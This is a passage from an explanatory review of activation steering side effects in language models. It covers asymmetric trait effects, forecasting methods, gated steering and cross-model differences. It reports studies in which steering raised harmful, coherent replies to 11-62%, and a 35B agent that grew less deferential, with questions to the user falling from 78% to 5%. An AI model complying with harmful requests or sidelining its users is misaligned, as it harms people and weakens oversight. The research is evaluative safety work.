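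Two traits sometimes affected each other with opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it more open about uncertainty, but steering it towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. The signs were opposite in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant.

Such cases limit the usefulness of a popular safety check, which measures the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. The similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it can't predict when steering with A affects B in the opposite way to how steering with B affects A. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Making the vectors for warmth and sycophancy independent may also fail to separate the two traits, because independent vectors can still affect each other's behaviour.

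Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast, which uses only unsteered text:

predicted effect = r · (Wv)

Here v is the steering vector, W is a map that predicts how a change at the steered layer will affect activations a few layers later, and r is a linear probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. If Wv points along r, the other behaviour should increase. For the largest predicted effects, the method predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect.

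Later training can also give steering new side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied pairs of behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B and found that steering towards one brought out the other only after fine-tuning had linked them. Without that fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength tested. An operator who updates a model would therefore need to test its steering vectors again.

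### When steering makes a model unsafe

"Emergent misalignment" occurs when training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that steering can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They tested six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on two collections of harmful requests, covering subjects such as disinformation and economic harm. They counted a reply as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

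Unsteered models gave such replies at most 4.3% of the time. Steering with vectors derived from one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour raised the rate to between 11% and 58% on one collection and between 15% and 62% on the other. In all six models, steering did more harm than the corresponding fine-tuning.

Vectors from a safe comparison did not cause a similar increase, so the results give no reason to think that a politeness vector would make a model dangerous. The tests measured only compliance with harmful requests, which is one part of what "misalignment" usually means. But they show that checking a model's weights is not enough, so anyone who deploys a steered model should run the safety tests with the steering switched on.

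### Steering only where it is needed

One way to limit side effects is to leave most activations alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to any existing method:

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

T(h) is the fully steered activation, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier outputs at each layer. The classifier learns to distinguish texts with unwanted content from a control set that steering should leave unchanged. If T adds αv, the formula becomes h + gαv, which has the same form as the formula in DRAS, a role-steering method.

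The gated method reduced toxic text while preserving more of the model's general ability than steering everywhere did. For emotional support, the control set could include casual chat about sledding, to train the gate to stay closed during such conversations. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a gate can open or close at the wrong time. Siu and colleagues found that a simpler gate, which decides once per prompt whether to steer, usually reduced side effects but worked poorly for bias because the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

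### Other models and larger ones

A vector's numbers only have meaning inside the model that produced them, and two models may have activations of different lengths. When researchers say that steering works on several models, they usually mean that they repeated the procedure on each one.

The same steering procedure can have different effects in different models. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easy or hard to steer in Llama tended to be the same in Qwen. But when Siu and colleagues steered models towards better moral judgement, Llama-3.1-8B improved by up to 21.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B hardly improved. Steering against one type of hallucination moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma-2-2B's to the left. A side effect found in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

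Most results on social steering come from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main exceptions are the trial of relationship-seeking AI, which used Llama-3.1-70B, and the honesty and compassion tests with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. These studies show that steering can change social behaviour in larger models, but not whether steering gets easier or more precise as models grow.

One larger test gives reason to doubt that steering changes only the intended trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent towards five traits, including autonomy, persistence and tool use. The agent ran on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token. All five vectors mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector, for example, changed persistence by 0.52 standard deviations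 and autonomy by 1.29.

The agent still used its autonomy differently under each vector. Without steering, 78% of its actions were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, this fell to 5%, and the agent mostly ran code or searched the web. With the tool-use vector, 88% of its actions were web searches. Although named only for tools, the tool-use vector also changed the agent's social behaviour, because the agent consulted the user much less often.

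*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains, mostly of 1 to 3 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B on reasoning and reading questions. Llama's score on one test of common sense rose from 78.1% to 80.0%. These results show that a carefully targeted intervention can help a large model, but they are little evidence of how the model would negotiate or comfort someone.

Large-scale tests are scarce partly for practical reasons. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that open-source steering libraries don't yet support large deployments in which several processors share the work of each layer.

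In the Qwen3.5 family, Cao and colleagues found that steered models gave harmful replies more often at 9 and 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion, so larger models are not necessarily safer to steer. Tests on small models can show which side effects to look for, but an operator would have to measure how large those effects are in the model that people will use.
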